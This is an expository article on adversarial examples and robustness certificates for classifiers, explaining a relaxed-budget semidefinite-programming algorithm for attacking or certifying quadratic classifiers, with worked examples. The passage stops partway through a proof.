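# Adversarial attacks and robustness certificates with a relaxed perturbation budget

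## Attacks, certificates and why the exact question is hard

A classifier is a function that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels. It might take the pixel values of a photograph and return "cat" or "dog". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a change too small for a person to notice can make a deep neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since found adversarial examples in speech recognition, image captioning and malware detection.

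The exact question is whether any change to a given input, within some small size, makes the classifier err. For the simplest classifiers, a formula gives the answer. For many others, the question is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is both fast and always correct. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) looked for algorithms that are fast because they may return an attack somewhat larger than the size the user specified.

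A classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, computes a score g(x) from an input x, which is a list of n numbers (the features). It outputs the sign of the score, counting zero as +1. An adversary adds a change z to the input, and the budget δ is the largest allowed size of z. The changed input x + z is an adversarial example if z is within the budget and g(x + z) has a different sign from g(x). This definition applies whether or not the classifier labeled x correctly. A classifier with more than two labels computes one score per label and picks the highest, so the adversary has to make another label's score exceed the current label's. Each alternative label therefore gives a two-label problem in which g is the difference between the two scores.

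### Norms and budgets

The size of z depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. On a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives a change of ℓ∞ norm 0.1, ℓ2 norm 2.8 and ℓ1 norm 78.4. Adding 0.1 to only one pixel gives a change of norm 0.1 in all three, so the two changes have the same ℓ∞ norm.

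Most work on the problem nevertheless uses ℓ∞. One early reason, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, is that digital devices store pixel values in steps and don't register smaller changes. The same paper objects that a human observer also reacts to how many pixels change, which favours ℓ1 or ℓ2. Researchers use all three norms as stand-ins for what a person can see, which none of them measures.

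The mathematics depends on the shape of the region that a budget allows. Under ℓ∞ the region is a box, so each feature can change by up to δ in either direction, regardless of the others. Under ℓ2 it is a ball, so a large change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the rest.

### Failed attacks and certificates

The exact radius r₀ of an input is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.3 proves that r₀ is at most 0.3, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the altered input. A failed attack proves nothing about r₀, since a better search might have succeeded.

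In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) recall two defences, defensive distillation and training against a simple one-step attack, that withstood existing attacks until other researchers built stronger ones. They also explain why training against a heuristic attack can mislead. The loss that the attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the bound may be loosest at the points where the classifier looks safest. An optimizer that minimizes this loss will tend to move towards those points.

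A certificate is a checkable proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of one input, which makes that distance a lower bound on r₀. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out that 0 is always a valid lower bound, so a certificate is useful only when its distance is reasonably close to r₀. They also distinguish certificates from estimates such as CLEVER, an earlier robustness score that uses extreme value statistics to estimate a lower bound on r₀. CLEVER's estimates are close to r₀ on small networks, but they come without proof.

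Certificates for single inputs can be combined to bound a network's error on a whole test set. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it mislabelled 4.2% of unaltered test images. Their certificates showed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, including any invented later, could push the error above 35%. The true worst-case error may well be lower.

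In principle, r₀ itself can be found by binary search, given a procedure that always decides correctly whether an adversarial example exists within a chosen distance. Some exact verification software works this way on small networks, but the decision procedure is the difficult part.

### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier the procedure is a line of arithmetic. The score is g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the w's are fixed weights and b is a constant. A change z moves the score by w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. Suppose the score is positive and the adversary wants to push it below zero inside a box of radius δ. The term wᵢzᵢ is lowest when zᵢ takes its full allowance against the sign of the weight: −δ if wᵢ is positive, +δ if it is negative. Each term then contributes −δ|wᵢ|, and no choice for one feature interferes with the choice for another. The lowest score in the box is therefore g(x)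 − δ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. It reaches zero at

r₀ = |g(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

Take three features with weights (2, −1, 0.5), constant −0.5 and input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the absolute weights sum to 3.5, so the exact radius is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the lowest score the adversary can reach is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, which is a certificate because it is positive. With a budget of 0.25, the adversary can move the input to (0.35, 0.45, 0.15), which lowers the score to −0.175 and flips the label. With a budget of exactly 0.2, the lowest reachable score is zero, and any larger budget is enough to flip the label.

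The same reasoning works for other norms, with a different norm of the weights in the denominator. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the general formula. For an ℓ2 budget, the denominator is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which gives 0.7 / 2.29, or about 0.31, in the example. For an ℓ1 budget, it is the largest absolute weight, which gives 0.35, and the best attack changes only the first feature. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states that a change fools a linear classifier if and only if it moves the score towards the other label by more than the margin, which is the score's original distance from zero.

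Awasthi and colleagues note that the sign rule takes time proportional to the number of features and finds an attack whenever one exists, so linear classifiers need no relaxation. Stacking linear layers changes little, because the result is still linear. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), verifying a network whose units only output weighted sums reduces to linear programming, which has fast algorithms, but verification becomes NP-hard once the units apply the ReLU function max(0, ·).

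When the score g is curved, an attacker can still take its gradient at x, treat it as a weight vector and apply the sign rule. This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), a common one-step attack. Raghunathan and colleagues observe that FGSM is reliable only when g is close to linear across the whole box. They also note that some defences bend the score sharply near the training points, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the score elsewhere in the box.

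### A quadratic score over a box

The sign rule works because each feature can be set independently. A quadratic score contains products zᵢzⱼ, and the sign of each product depends on two features. The choices that suit one product can conflict with those that suit another, and a well-known graph problem shows how severe these conflicts can be.

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges. The maximum-cut problem asks for a division of the points into two groups that makes as many edges as possible run between the groups. In a triangle the answer is two of the three edges: once points 1 and 2 are in different groups, point 3 has to join one of them. To write this as algebra, give each point a number zᵢ, +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The number of edges that cross is

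cut(z) = ¼ [(z₁ − z₂)² + (z₂ − z₃)² + (z₁ − z₃)²],

because each bracket is 4 when its two points are in different groups and 0 when they are together.

The maximum stays the same if the z's can take any values between −1 and 1, which is an ℓ∞ box of radius 1. With all but one z fixed, the expression is an upward-opening parabola in the remaining z, or a constant, so its value at one of the endpoints is at least as large as at any point in between. Moving the z's to such endpoints one at a time leads from any point in the box to a corner without lowering the expression, and the corners are the divisions into two groups.

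To get a classifier, let the input be the origin and the score be g(z) = c − cut(z), with c a positive constant. The label at the origin is +1, and an adversarial example within budget 1 exists exactly when some division cuts more than c edges. For the triangle with c = 1.5, the change (1, 1, −1) cuts two edges, which lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label. With c = 2.5, no change in the box flips the label. FGSM produces no perturbation in either case, because the gradient at the origin is zero. Scaling the box to radius δ multiplies the maximum of cut(z) by δ², so the exact radius is √(c/m) for a graph with maximum cut m, which is √(c/2) for the triangle.

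The construction works for every graph, with one feature per point. A graph has a cut of at least k edges exactly when the classifier with c = k − ½ has an adversarial example within budget 1. A fast exact test for quadratic classifiers would therefore also be a fast exact test for maximum cut.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n³. With 784 features, n³ is about 480 million steps, which a computer can handle easily. Trying all the corners of the box would take 2⁷⁸⁴ steps, a number with 237 digits. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Maximum cut is NP-hard, and by the construction above, so is the search for adversarial examples of quadratic classifiers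 in a box. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still unproven in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote about the solution of a related algebraic problem.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual graphs and classifiers are easy. It also doesn't mean that a problem needs exponential time. That stronger claim was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a proof that it is false. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month later. These proofs have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would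 fit into any computer's memory.

### The same quadratic over a round ball

If the budget limits the ℓ2 norm, the exact problem is no longer hard. The best z for a pure quadratic form points along the top eigenvector of its matrix, and the maximum is δ² times the largest eigenvalue. For the triangle, that eigenvalue is 0.75. With c = 1.5, the exact ℓ2 radius is therefore √2, and the change (1, −1, 0) brings the score to zero.

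Adding a linear term turns this into the trust-region problem, which also arises in many general-purpose optimization methods. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (2014) describes it as non-convex but solvable in polynomial time. Because the problem is non-convex, a search that only moves uphill can stop at a local maximum that is not the best one. The problem is still tractable because the ball imposes a single constraint. If A is the matrix of the quadratic part and b the vector of linear coefficients, a best z on the surface of the ball satisfies (λI − A)z = b/2 for one unknown number λ. Outside a degenerate case, a one-dimensional search finds the λ that gives z the length δ. A box limits each feature separately, and no search over a single number can handle all those limits. A quadratic classifier with several labels needs one trust-region computation per rival label.

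The ball also gives a rough certificate for the box. A box of radius δ fits inside a ball of radius δ√n, so the maximum over the ball is at least as large as the maximum over the box. For the triangle, this gives an upper bound of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Since 2.25 is less than 2.5, this proves the classifier with c = 2.5 safe within ℓ∞ budget 1 without checking any corners of the box.

### Semidefinite programs and approximation

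A semidefinite program (SDP) is a more careful relaxation. It replaces each number zᵢ with a vector uᵢ that has as many coordinates as there are points, and each product zᵢzⱼ with the inner product uᵢ·uⱼ. For maximum cut, the vectors have length 1, and the SDP maximizes the sum of ½(1 − uᵢ·uⱼ) over the edges. The problem is convex when the unknown is the matrix of all inner products. The objective is linear in this matrix, and the matrices that can arise from vectors are exactly the positive semidefinite ones, which form a convex set. Known algorithms solve SDPs to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

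Every division into two groups is a special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the SDP's maximum is never below the true one. Computer scientists call such a loosened problem a relaxation. In the triangle, the three vectors are 120 degrees apart, each inner product is −½, and the total is 2.25. The squared length of u₁ + u₂ + u₃ cannot be negative, so the three inner products sum to at least −1.5, and no arrangement gives a larger total. The eigenvalue bound above has the same value only because the triangle is so symmetric. The SDP bound is never worse than the eigenvalue bound, and on lopsided graphs it can be much better.

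Because of the relaxation, the bound is 2.25 rather than the true maximum of 2. In a box of radius δ, the bound becomes 2.25δ², and the SDP certifies the classifier if this is below c.

| Constant c | Exact radius r₀ | Radius up to which the SDP certifies | Situation at budget δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.866 | 0.816 | An attack exists |
| 2.2 | 1.049 | 0.989 | No attack exists, but the SDP cannot prove it |
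| 2.5 | 1.118 | 1.054 | The SDP proves that no attack exists |

An attacker has to convert the vectors returned by the SDP into numbers. Michel Goemans and David Williamson gave the standard method for maximum cut in 1995, and *SDP Gaps and UGC-Hardness for Max-Cut-Gain* (2009) summarizes it. The method draws a random Gaussian vector and assigns each point +1 or −1, according to the sign of the inner product between the point's own vector and the random one. In the triangle, this always separates one point from the other two, which is a best cut.

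On other graphs it can fall short, and the approximation factor measures by how much. An algorithm for a maximization problem has factor α if its solution is always worth at least α times the best one. Assigning each point to a group by coin toss cuts each edge with probability ½, which gives a factor of ½ on average. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm achieves about 0.87857. Bhangale and Khot (2019), in *Simultaneous Max-Cut is harder to approximate than Max-Cut*, could call this factor optimal only by assuming Khot's unique games conjecture. OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a proof that beating the Goemans–Williamson factor by any fixed amount is NP-hard, which does not rely on the conjecture.

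A factor of this kind is of limited use to someone attacking a classifier. Suppose the best change in the box would lower the score by 2, and a drop of 1.9 is enough to flip the label. A change that achieves 88% of the best drop lowers the score by 1.76, so the label stays the same, and the attacker cannot tell whether a better change exists. Awasthi and colleagues therefore require the full drop in score and let the change exceed the box by a limited factor.

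## The relaxed problem: find an attack within γδ or rule one out within δ

Awasthi and colleagues relax the exact question by adding a budget factor γ ≥ 1. Given a classifier, an input x and a budget δ, an algorithm for the relaxed problem must either return an adversarial example at distance at most γδ from x or certify that x has no adversarial example within distance δ. For instance, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 2, it either finds an attack that changes no feature by more than 0.2 or proves that no attack succeeds by changing features by at most 0.1. Setting γ = 1 gives the exact question.

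The idea is older than adversarial examples. *Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Unrelated Parallel Machines* (Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos, 1987) applies it to the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of machines can finish a set of jobs by a deadline d. A "ρ-relaxed decision procedure" either finds a schedule that finishes by ρd or shows that no schedule finishes by d. The paper gives a polynomial-time procedure with ρ = 2.

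### Three cases for the exact radius

If r₀ is at most δ, an adversarial example exists within the budget, so a certificate would be false and the algorithm has to return an attack. This attack may be further away than the nearest one. If r₀ is greater than γδ, there is no attack within reach to return, and the algorithm has to certify. If r₀ lies between δ and γδ, in the gap zone, both answers are correct and the algorithm may give either. (When r₀ equals δ exactly, a certificate can also be correct, because the label may change only just beyond that distance.)

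The algorithm doesn't need to determine which case it is in. The maximum-cut classifiers of the previous section show how the relaxation can turn an NP-hard problem into a very easy one. Their score is c − cut(z), the input is the origin, and the adversary has to push cut(z) above c. If the graph has e edges, cut(z) is at most eδ² in a box of radius δ, because each edge adds at most δ². When eδ² is at most c, this bound certifies that there is no attack within δ.

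If eδ² is greater than c, the algorithm places the points one at a time into two groups, putting each point in the group with fewer of its already placed neighbours. At least half of the e edges then run between the groups. The algorithm next sets z to +√2·δ on one group and −√2·δ on the other. Each edge between the groups adds 2δ² to cut(z), so cut(z) is at least eδ². This is more than c, so the label flips. Counting edges and dividing the points this way therefore solves the relaxed problem for these classifiers with γ = √2.

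For the triangle, which has three edges and a maximum cut of two, the method gives these answers at δ = 1:

| Constant c | Exact radius r₀ | Correct answers | Answer of the edge-counting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.866 | Attack only | Attack |
| 2.2 | 1.049 | Either | Attack |
| 3 | 1.225 | Either | Certificate |
| 5 | 1.581 | Certificate only | Certificate |

The classifiers with c = 2.2 and c = 3 are both in the gap zone, yet they get different answers. Finding an attack with δ = 1 therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is vulnerable at distance 1. The classifier with c = 2.2 isn't vulnerable at that distance, although the semidefinite bound of the previous section could not prove this.

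Software that checks formulas over the real numbers has a similar convention. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) let a solver return either that a formula has no solution or that a slightly loosened version of it has one. They add: "When the two cases overlap, either decision can be returned." The exact problem is undecidable for formulas with the sine function, so no algorithm can solve it in every case. The loosened problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, provided the variables are confined to bounded intervals. However, a solution of the loosened formula may not solve the original one, whereas an attack from the gap zone is still a genuine adversarial example, only further away.

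A gap doesn't always lead to a fast algorithm. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) puts the gap on a network's outputs. An algorithm must decide whether some input in a given region brings the output within a set distance of a target region, or no input brings it within twice that distance. It doesn't have to handle networks that fall between these two cases. The task is NP-complete even for networks with at most six units per layer, for tanh, sigmoid and many other smooth activation functions. An algorithm that either found an input that brings the output within twice the distance, or proved that no input brings it within the distance itself, would also solve this task, so it can't be fast unless P = NP.

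### From an optimizer to an attack or a certificate

Proposition 4.1 of Awasthi and colleagues reduces the relaxed problem to an optimization problem. Let y be the label of x, either +1 or −1, and define

h(z) = −y · g(x + z).

Because of the factor −y, the adversary tries to make h large for either label. If y is +1, the change z flips the label when h(z) > 0. If y is −1, z flips it when h(z) ≥ 0, because a score of zero counts as +1. In both cases, if z flips the label, so does every change with an equal or larger value of h.

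Now suppose that an optimizer always returns a change ẑ with two properties:

- ‖ẑ‖ ≤ γδ
- h(ẑ) ≥ h(z) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ

The optimizer may search within γδ, but it only has to match the best value of h within δ. The algorithm calls the optimizer once to get ẑ, then runs the classifier on x + ẑ. If the label differs from y, then x + ẑ is an adversarial example within γδ. If the label is still y, the algorithm certifies that no adversarial example exists within δ, since h(z) is at most h(ẑ) for every z within δ.

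The argument works for any norm and any score function, so the only difficulty is building the optimizer. For a linear classifier, the sign rule achieves γ = 1. With several labels, the algorithm runs the optimizer once per rival label. It returns an attack if any run finds one and a certificate otherwise.

The same proof covers a slightly different definition of an adversarial example, in which the classifier's output must differ from a given correct label. Setting y to that label is enough. If the classifier already mislabels x, the zero perturbation counts as an attack.

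The proof would still work if h(ẑ) only had to be positive whenever some z within δ makes h positive. Awasthi and colleagues point out that this condition is no easier for an optimizer to meet, because the constant term of the score can be anything. Write h(z) = p(z) − c, where c is a constant, and let M be the largest value of p within δ. For every c below M, the optimizer has to find a point where p exceeds c. Since c can be arbitrarily close to M, an optimizer that works for every constant has to match M up to an arbitrarily small error.

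### Why the budget is relaxed and not the score

Approximation algorithms usually satisfy the constraint but can give a suboptimal objective value. Here the algorithm could approximate either the drop in the score, p, or the whole expression h = p − c. An algorithm that approximates p can miss an existing attack, as in the earlier example, where 88% of the best drop was not enough to flip the label.

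Approximating the maximum of h within any constant factor is at least as hard as deciding exactly whether an attack exists, which is NP-hard for quadratic classifiers in a box. An algorithm that reached even 1% of the maximum whenever that maximum is positive would reach a positive value, so it would find an attack whenever one exists.

Researchers in polynomial optimization take care to avoid this trap. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere*, approximate the largest absolute value of a polynomial and warn that maximizing the polynomial itself raises subtle issues when its degree is even. *Approximation Algorithms for Optimization of Real-Valued General Conjugate Complex Forms* (2016) defines the usual approximation ratio only for problems whose maximum is at least zero, and for other problems uses a relative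 ratio, which measures progress from the minimum towards the maximum. The relative ratio doesn't settle whether the label can change either. If h ranges from −10 to 1, a point 90% of the way up has the value −0.1, and the label stays the same there.

Another option is to allow a fixed error in the score. The verifier in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest margin between the current label's score and a rival's score within the budget. It splits the problem into smaller cases until it finds an attack, proves that the margin stays positive, or encloses the smallest margin in an interval of width at most ε. If this interval contains zero, the verifier has not determined whether an attack exists. The relaxed problem has no such undecided outcome, but its two answers refer to different distances, γδ for an attack and δ for a proof that none exists.

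Whether slack in the distance is acceptable depends on what the budget represents. *Using Dual Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Problems* (Hochbaum and Shmoys, 1987) allows similar slack when packing objects into bins. Its algorithm never uses more bins than the best packing, but it may overfill each bin by a small fraction. They argue that this suits applications in which the capacity is "either not known precisely or simply not rigid". An adversarial attack either changes the label or doesn't, but its distance budget is usually inexact in this way, because nobody can name the exact size at which a change to an image becomes visible.

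This defence works only when γ is moderate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. Once γδ reaches 0.5, the grey image is a valid attack on every input whose label differs from the label of plain grey. With γ = 4, this happens at δ = 0.125.

To keep attacks within a strict limit δ, one can run the algorithm with the smaller budget δ/γ. It then either finds an attack within δ or certifies that none exists within the smaller distance δ/γ. Awasthi and colleagues shrank the budget this way when they attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their limit was 0.3 per pixel, and they ran the optimization with a budget of 0.021, or 7% of that limit.

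### A factor γ in the budget is a factor γ² in the score

Let q be a homogeneous quadratic form, which is a sum of terms aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ with no linear or constant part. Then q(tz) = t²q(z) for every number t, so slack in the budget can be converted into slack in the objective, and vice versa. Let M be the largest value of q within δ.

If an algorithm finds a point ẑ within γδ such that q(ẑ) ≥ M, then ẑ/γ is within δ and q(ẑ/γ) ≥ M/γ². Conversely, if it finds a point within δ where q is at least M/γ², multiplying that point by γ gives a point within γδ where q is at least M.

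A budget factor of 4 thus corresponds to reaching one sixteenth of the best value within the original budget. Approximation results for maximum cut convert to budget factors in the same way. The greedy division above cuts at least half as many edges as the best one, which gives a budget factor of 1/√0.5 = √2. The Goemans–Williamson factor of about 0.87857 gives a budget factor of about 1.067. For forms without squared terms, Awasthi and colleagues use this equivalence to connect their problem to Quadratic Programming, a well-studied problem in which each variable is +1 or −1.

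A linear term breaks the equivalence. For example, with a single feature, a budget of 1 and p(z) = 4z − 4z², the largest value is 1, at z = 0.5. The point z = 0.85 gives 0.51, which is more than half of the maximum. Multiplying it by √2 gives z = 1.202, where p is −0.97. The scaled attack is worse because the negative squared term grows faster than the linear one.

Linear terms arise even when the classifier's score is a pure quadratic form zᵀAz with a symmetric matrix A, because shifting the origin to an input x adds the term 2xᵀAz. Awasthi and colleagues therefore had to design an optimizer that handles linear terms directly, rather than scale up the output of an existing approximation algorithm.

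They call the guarantee a (1, γ)-bicriteria approximation because the solution does at least as well on the objective as the best one within the original budget, but may exceed that budget by a factor of up to γ. *Bicriteria Network Design Problems* (Marathe, Ravi and colleagues, 2008) defines the general notion for networks that must have both low cost and short delays. Its (α, β)-approximation uses at most α times the budget for one quantity, and its value for the other is at most β times the best achievable within the budget. The paper lists the budget factor first, so in its notation the attack guarantee would be (γ, 1).

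Marathe and colleagues also show that an algorithm that minimizes delay under a cost budget can be converted into one that minimizes cost under a delay budget, with the two approximation factors swapped. For adversarial examples, the corresponding swap turns a search for an attack within a given budget into a search for the nearest attack.

### Bracketing the exact radius

We can make this swap by running the relaxed test at several budgets. Each certificate at a budget δ gives the lower bound r₀ ≥ δ, and each attack gives the upper bound r₀ ≤ γδ. Bisection keeps the largest budget that produced a certificate and the smallest that produced an attack, then tests a budget between them. The geometric mean of the two is a convenient choice because the goal is to find r₀ up to a factor.

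Suppose that γ = 4 and that r₀ is 0.10, which the user doesn't know. At budget 0.01 the test has to certify, because 0.10 is more than four times 0.01. At budget 0.16 it has to return an attack. Four more tests might go as follows:

| Budget tested | Answer | Range that must contain r₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | Certificate | 0.040 to 0.640 |
| 0.080 | Attack | 0.040 to 0.320 |
| 0.057 | Attack | 0.040 to 0.226 |
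| 0.048 | Certificate | 0.048 to 0.226 |

For all four budgets, r₀ is in the gap zone, so another algorithm could answer differently and end up with a different range. The bisection converges to a budget r at which the answers switch, which can be anywhere from r₀/4 to r₀, here from 0.025 to 0.10. The final range therefore runs from about r to about 4r. Its ends differ by a factor of about 4.8 after the four tests in the table, and about 4.1 after three more. Further tests bring this factor arbitrarily close to 4, but the guarantee alone never brings it below 4. A user who wants a single number can take 2r, which is wrong by at most a factor of about 2 in either direction.

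Measuring how far the attack lies from x can narrow the range further. The attack found at budget 0.057 is only guaranteed to lie within 0.226 of x. If it lies at distance 0.12, then r₀ is at most 0.12, and the range shrinks to 0.048 to 0.12. Moving the attack back towards x while the label stays flipped may lower the upper end again.

Lenstra and colleagues use the same kind of search to turn their relaxed procedure into an algorithm that produces schedules at most ρ times as long as the best one. In Hochbaum and Shmoys's version, stopping after k rounds of bisection loosens the guarantee by at most a factor of 1 + 2⁻ᵏ, which is an increase of less than 0.1% after ten rounds.

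Bisection with an exact verifier has no such floor, but each test may take a very long time. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) searched for the exact radius of 1,000 handwritten digits on a small fully connected ReLU network, to a precision of 0.001. Their baseline finished 160 digits within the time limit. Reusing facts learned in earlier tests on the same digit raised the number to 185. The search on the other 815 ran out of time before reaching that precision.

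## The semidefinite algorithm for quadratic classifiers

Awasthi and colleagues built the optimizer that the previous section's reduction needs for quadratic classifiers under an ℓ∞ budget. Their main theorem on attacks gives a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with budget factor γ = C√(log n), where n is the number of features and C is a constant. The algorithm solves the relaxed problem with probability at least 1 − η, where η is the allowed failure probability chosen by the user.

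Suppose the classifier's score is f(x) = xᵀQx + qᵀx + r, with a symmetric matrix Q, and the input x has label y. Expanding h(z) = −y·f(x + z) gives the polynomial

h(z) = zᵀAz + bᵀz + c,

with A = −yQ, b = −y(2Qx + q) and c = −y·f(x). The constant c is minus the score's distance from zero, so it is never positive. The adversary has to find a z for which the other two terms outweigh it.

### The vector program

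The SDP for maximum cut replaced each product of two variables with an inner product. A linear term bᵢzᵢ contains no such product, so it needs another device. The algorithm adds a unit vector u₀ that plays the role of the number 1, and reads zᵢ as zᵢ·1. It then solves this program:

- maximize Σ Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ + Σ bᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + c
- subject to ‖uᵢ‖² ≤ δ² for i = 1, …, n, and ‖u₀‖² = 1

As with maximum cut, the SDP's maximum is never below the true maximum, because every perturbation z in the box corresponds to a solution uᵢ = zᵢu₀ with the same value. If the SDP's maximum is negative, no adversarial example exists within δ, and the algorithm issues a certificate, which can be checked using the SDP's dual.

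For 784 features, the matrix of inner products has 785 rows and columns. It is symmetric, so it has 308,505 distinct entries. Factoring the matrix recovers the vectors. Solvers compute the maximum only up to a small error, so the sign of the maximum remains uncertain if the computed value is closer to zero than this error.

For a linear classifier, A is zero and the SDP separates into one problem per feature. The best uᵢ has length δ and points along u₀ if bᵢ is positive and in the opposite direction if bᵢ is negative. This is the sign rule in vector form, so the SDP's value is exactly the maximum of h.

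### Gaussian rounding

If the SDP's value is positive, the algorithm looks for an attack. It splits each vector uᵢ into a part along u₀ and a remainder uᵢ⊥ at right angles to u₀. Then it draws a vector ζ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and sets

ẑᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + ⟨uᵢ⊥, ζ⟩.

The first term is the same in every draw. The second is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖uᵢ⊥‖. Features whose remainders point in similar directions tend to get random terms of the same sign, and features with opposite remainders get opposite random terms. The algorithm repeats the draw O(log(1/η)) times and keeps the point with the highest h among those within γδ.

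The algorithm treats the vector u₀ differently from the others because u₀ represents the number 1 and has to keep that value. If the algorithm also projected u₀ onto a random direction, the result would be a random number instead of 1. Dividing all the coordinates by that number would restore the 1, but would make the perturbation very large whenever the number was close to zero.

The approach comes from algorithms by Yurii Nesterov and by Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth for Quadratic Programming, where the polynomial has no linear part and no squared terms. Those algorithms keep every variable at +1 or −1 and accept a lower value of the polynomial, so they need an extra step to round the Gaussian point to these values. *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) uses the Charikar–Wirth rounding with a parameter T of order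 √(log n). A quadratic part then keeps about 1/T² of its SDP value, apart from a small error.

This scaling step can ruin an attack when the classifier has a linear part, because the linear part keeps about 1/T of its SDP value while the quadratic part keeps only 1/T². Suppose the linear part contributes −3, the quadratic part +4 and the constant −0.5, so that h is 0.5. With T = 2, the linear and quadratic contributions become −1.5 and +1, and h falls to −1. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by leaving the Gaussian point at its full size and letting it exceed the box.

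Without squared terms such as aᵢᵢzᵢ², h is linear in each variable separately, so it attains its maximum over the box at a corner. If a squared term has a negative coefficient, the best zᵢ may lie strictly between −δ and +δ, and a rounding that always outputs ±δ would miss it. The SDP allows uᵢ to be shorter than δ, and the rounded ẑᵢ has mean square ‖uᵢ‖².

The one-feature polynomial 4z − 4z² from the previous section, with δ = 1, has both complications, and scaling up an approximate solution failed on it. If u = mu₀ + w, with w orthogonal to u₀, the SDP maximizes 4m − 4m² − 4‖w‖², which is largest at m = 0.5 and w = 0. Since w = 0, there is no random part, and every draw gives ẑ = 0.5, where the polynomial reaches its maximum of 1.

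### The average value of the rounded point

The proof of the budget factor starts from the averages of ẑᵢ and ẑᵢẑⱼ over the random draw. The average of ẑᵢ is ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩, because the Gaussian part has mean 0. For a product, the cross terms vanish and the rest is

E[ẑᵢẑⱼ] = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩⟨uⱼ, u₀⟩ + ⟨uᵢ⊥, uⱼ⊥⟩ = ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩.

This also holds for i = j, which is why the squared terms cause no trouble. Multiplying these averages by the coefficients of h and adding them up gives

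E[h(ẑ)] = the SDP's value.

So the rounded point ẑ matches the SDP's objective value on average, and that value is at least as high as the best perturbation within δ can achieve. The only drawback of the relaxation is that the size of ẑ may exceed δ.

### How often a draw reaches the average

A random quantity can almost always be below its average. *Intro to Hypercontractivity* (Bun, 2022) gives the example of a variable that equals 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ and 0 otherwise. Its average is 2⁻ⁿ, and for n = 20 it exceeds this average about once in a million draws. If h(ẑ) behaved this way, the algorithm would need far too many repetitions.

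Bun measures the danger by comparing a variable's fourth moment with the square of its second moment. A variable X is "B-reasonable" if E[X⁴] ≤ B·E[X²]². The smallest such B is 1 for a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, 9/5 for a uniform number between 0 and 1, and 2ⁿ for the rare variable above.

Hypercontractive inequalities imply that low-degree polynomials in many independent variables have a moderate B. One of them is Bonami's Lemma, which Bun (2022) states in *Hypercontractivity Continued*: if f is a polynomial of degree k in independent fair ±1 variables, then E[f⁴] ≤ 9ᵏE[f²]². The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables. The lemma also holds for Gaussian variables, because a Gaussian is the limit of scaled sums of independent ±1 variables. Since ẑ depends linearly on ζ, h(ẑ) is a polynomial of degree 2 in ζ, so B = 9² = 81 is enough.

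To see how this helps, let X be h(ẑ) minus its average, and let σ be its standard deviation. If σ is zero, every draw equals the average. Otherwise three short inequalities give the result:

1. By Hölder's inequality, E|X| is at least σ/√B.
2. Since X averages to zero, its positive part accounts for half of E|X|, which is at least σ/(2√B).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the positive part is at most σ times the square root of P(X > 0).

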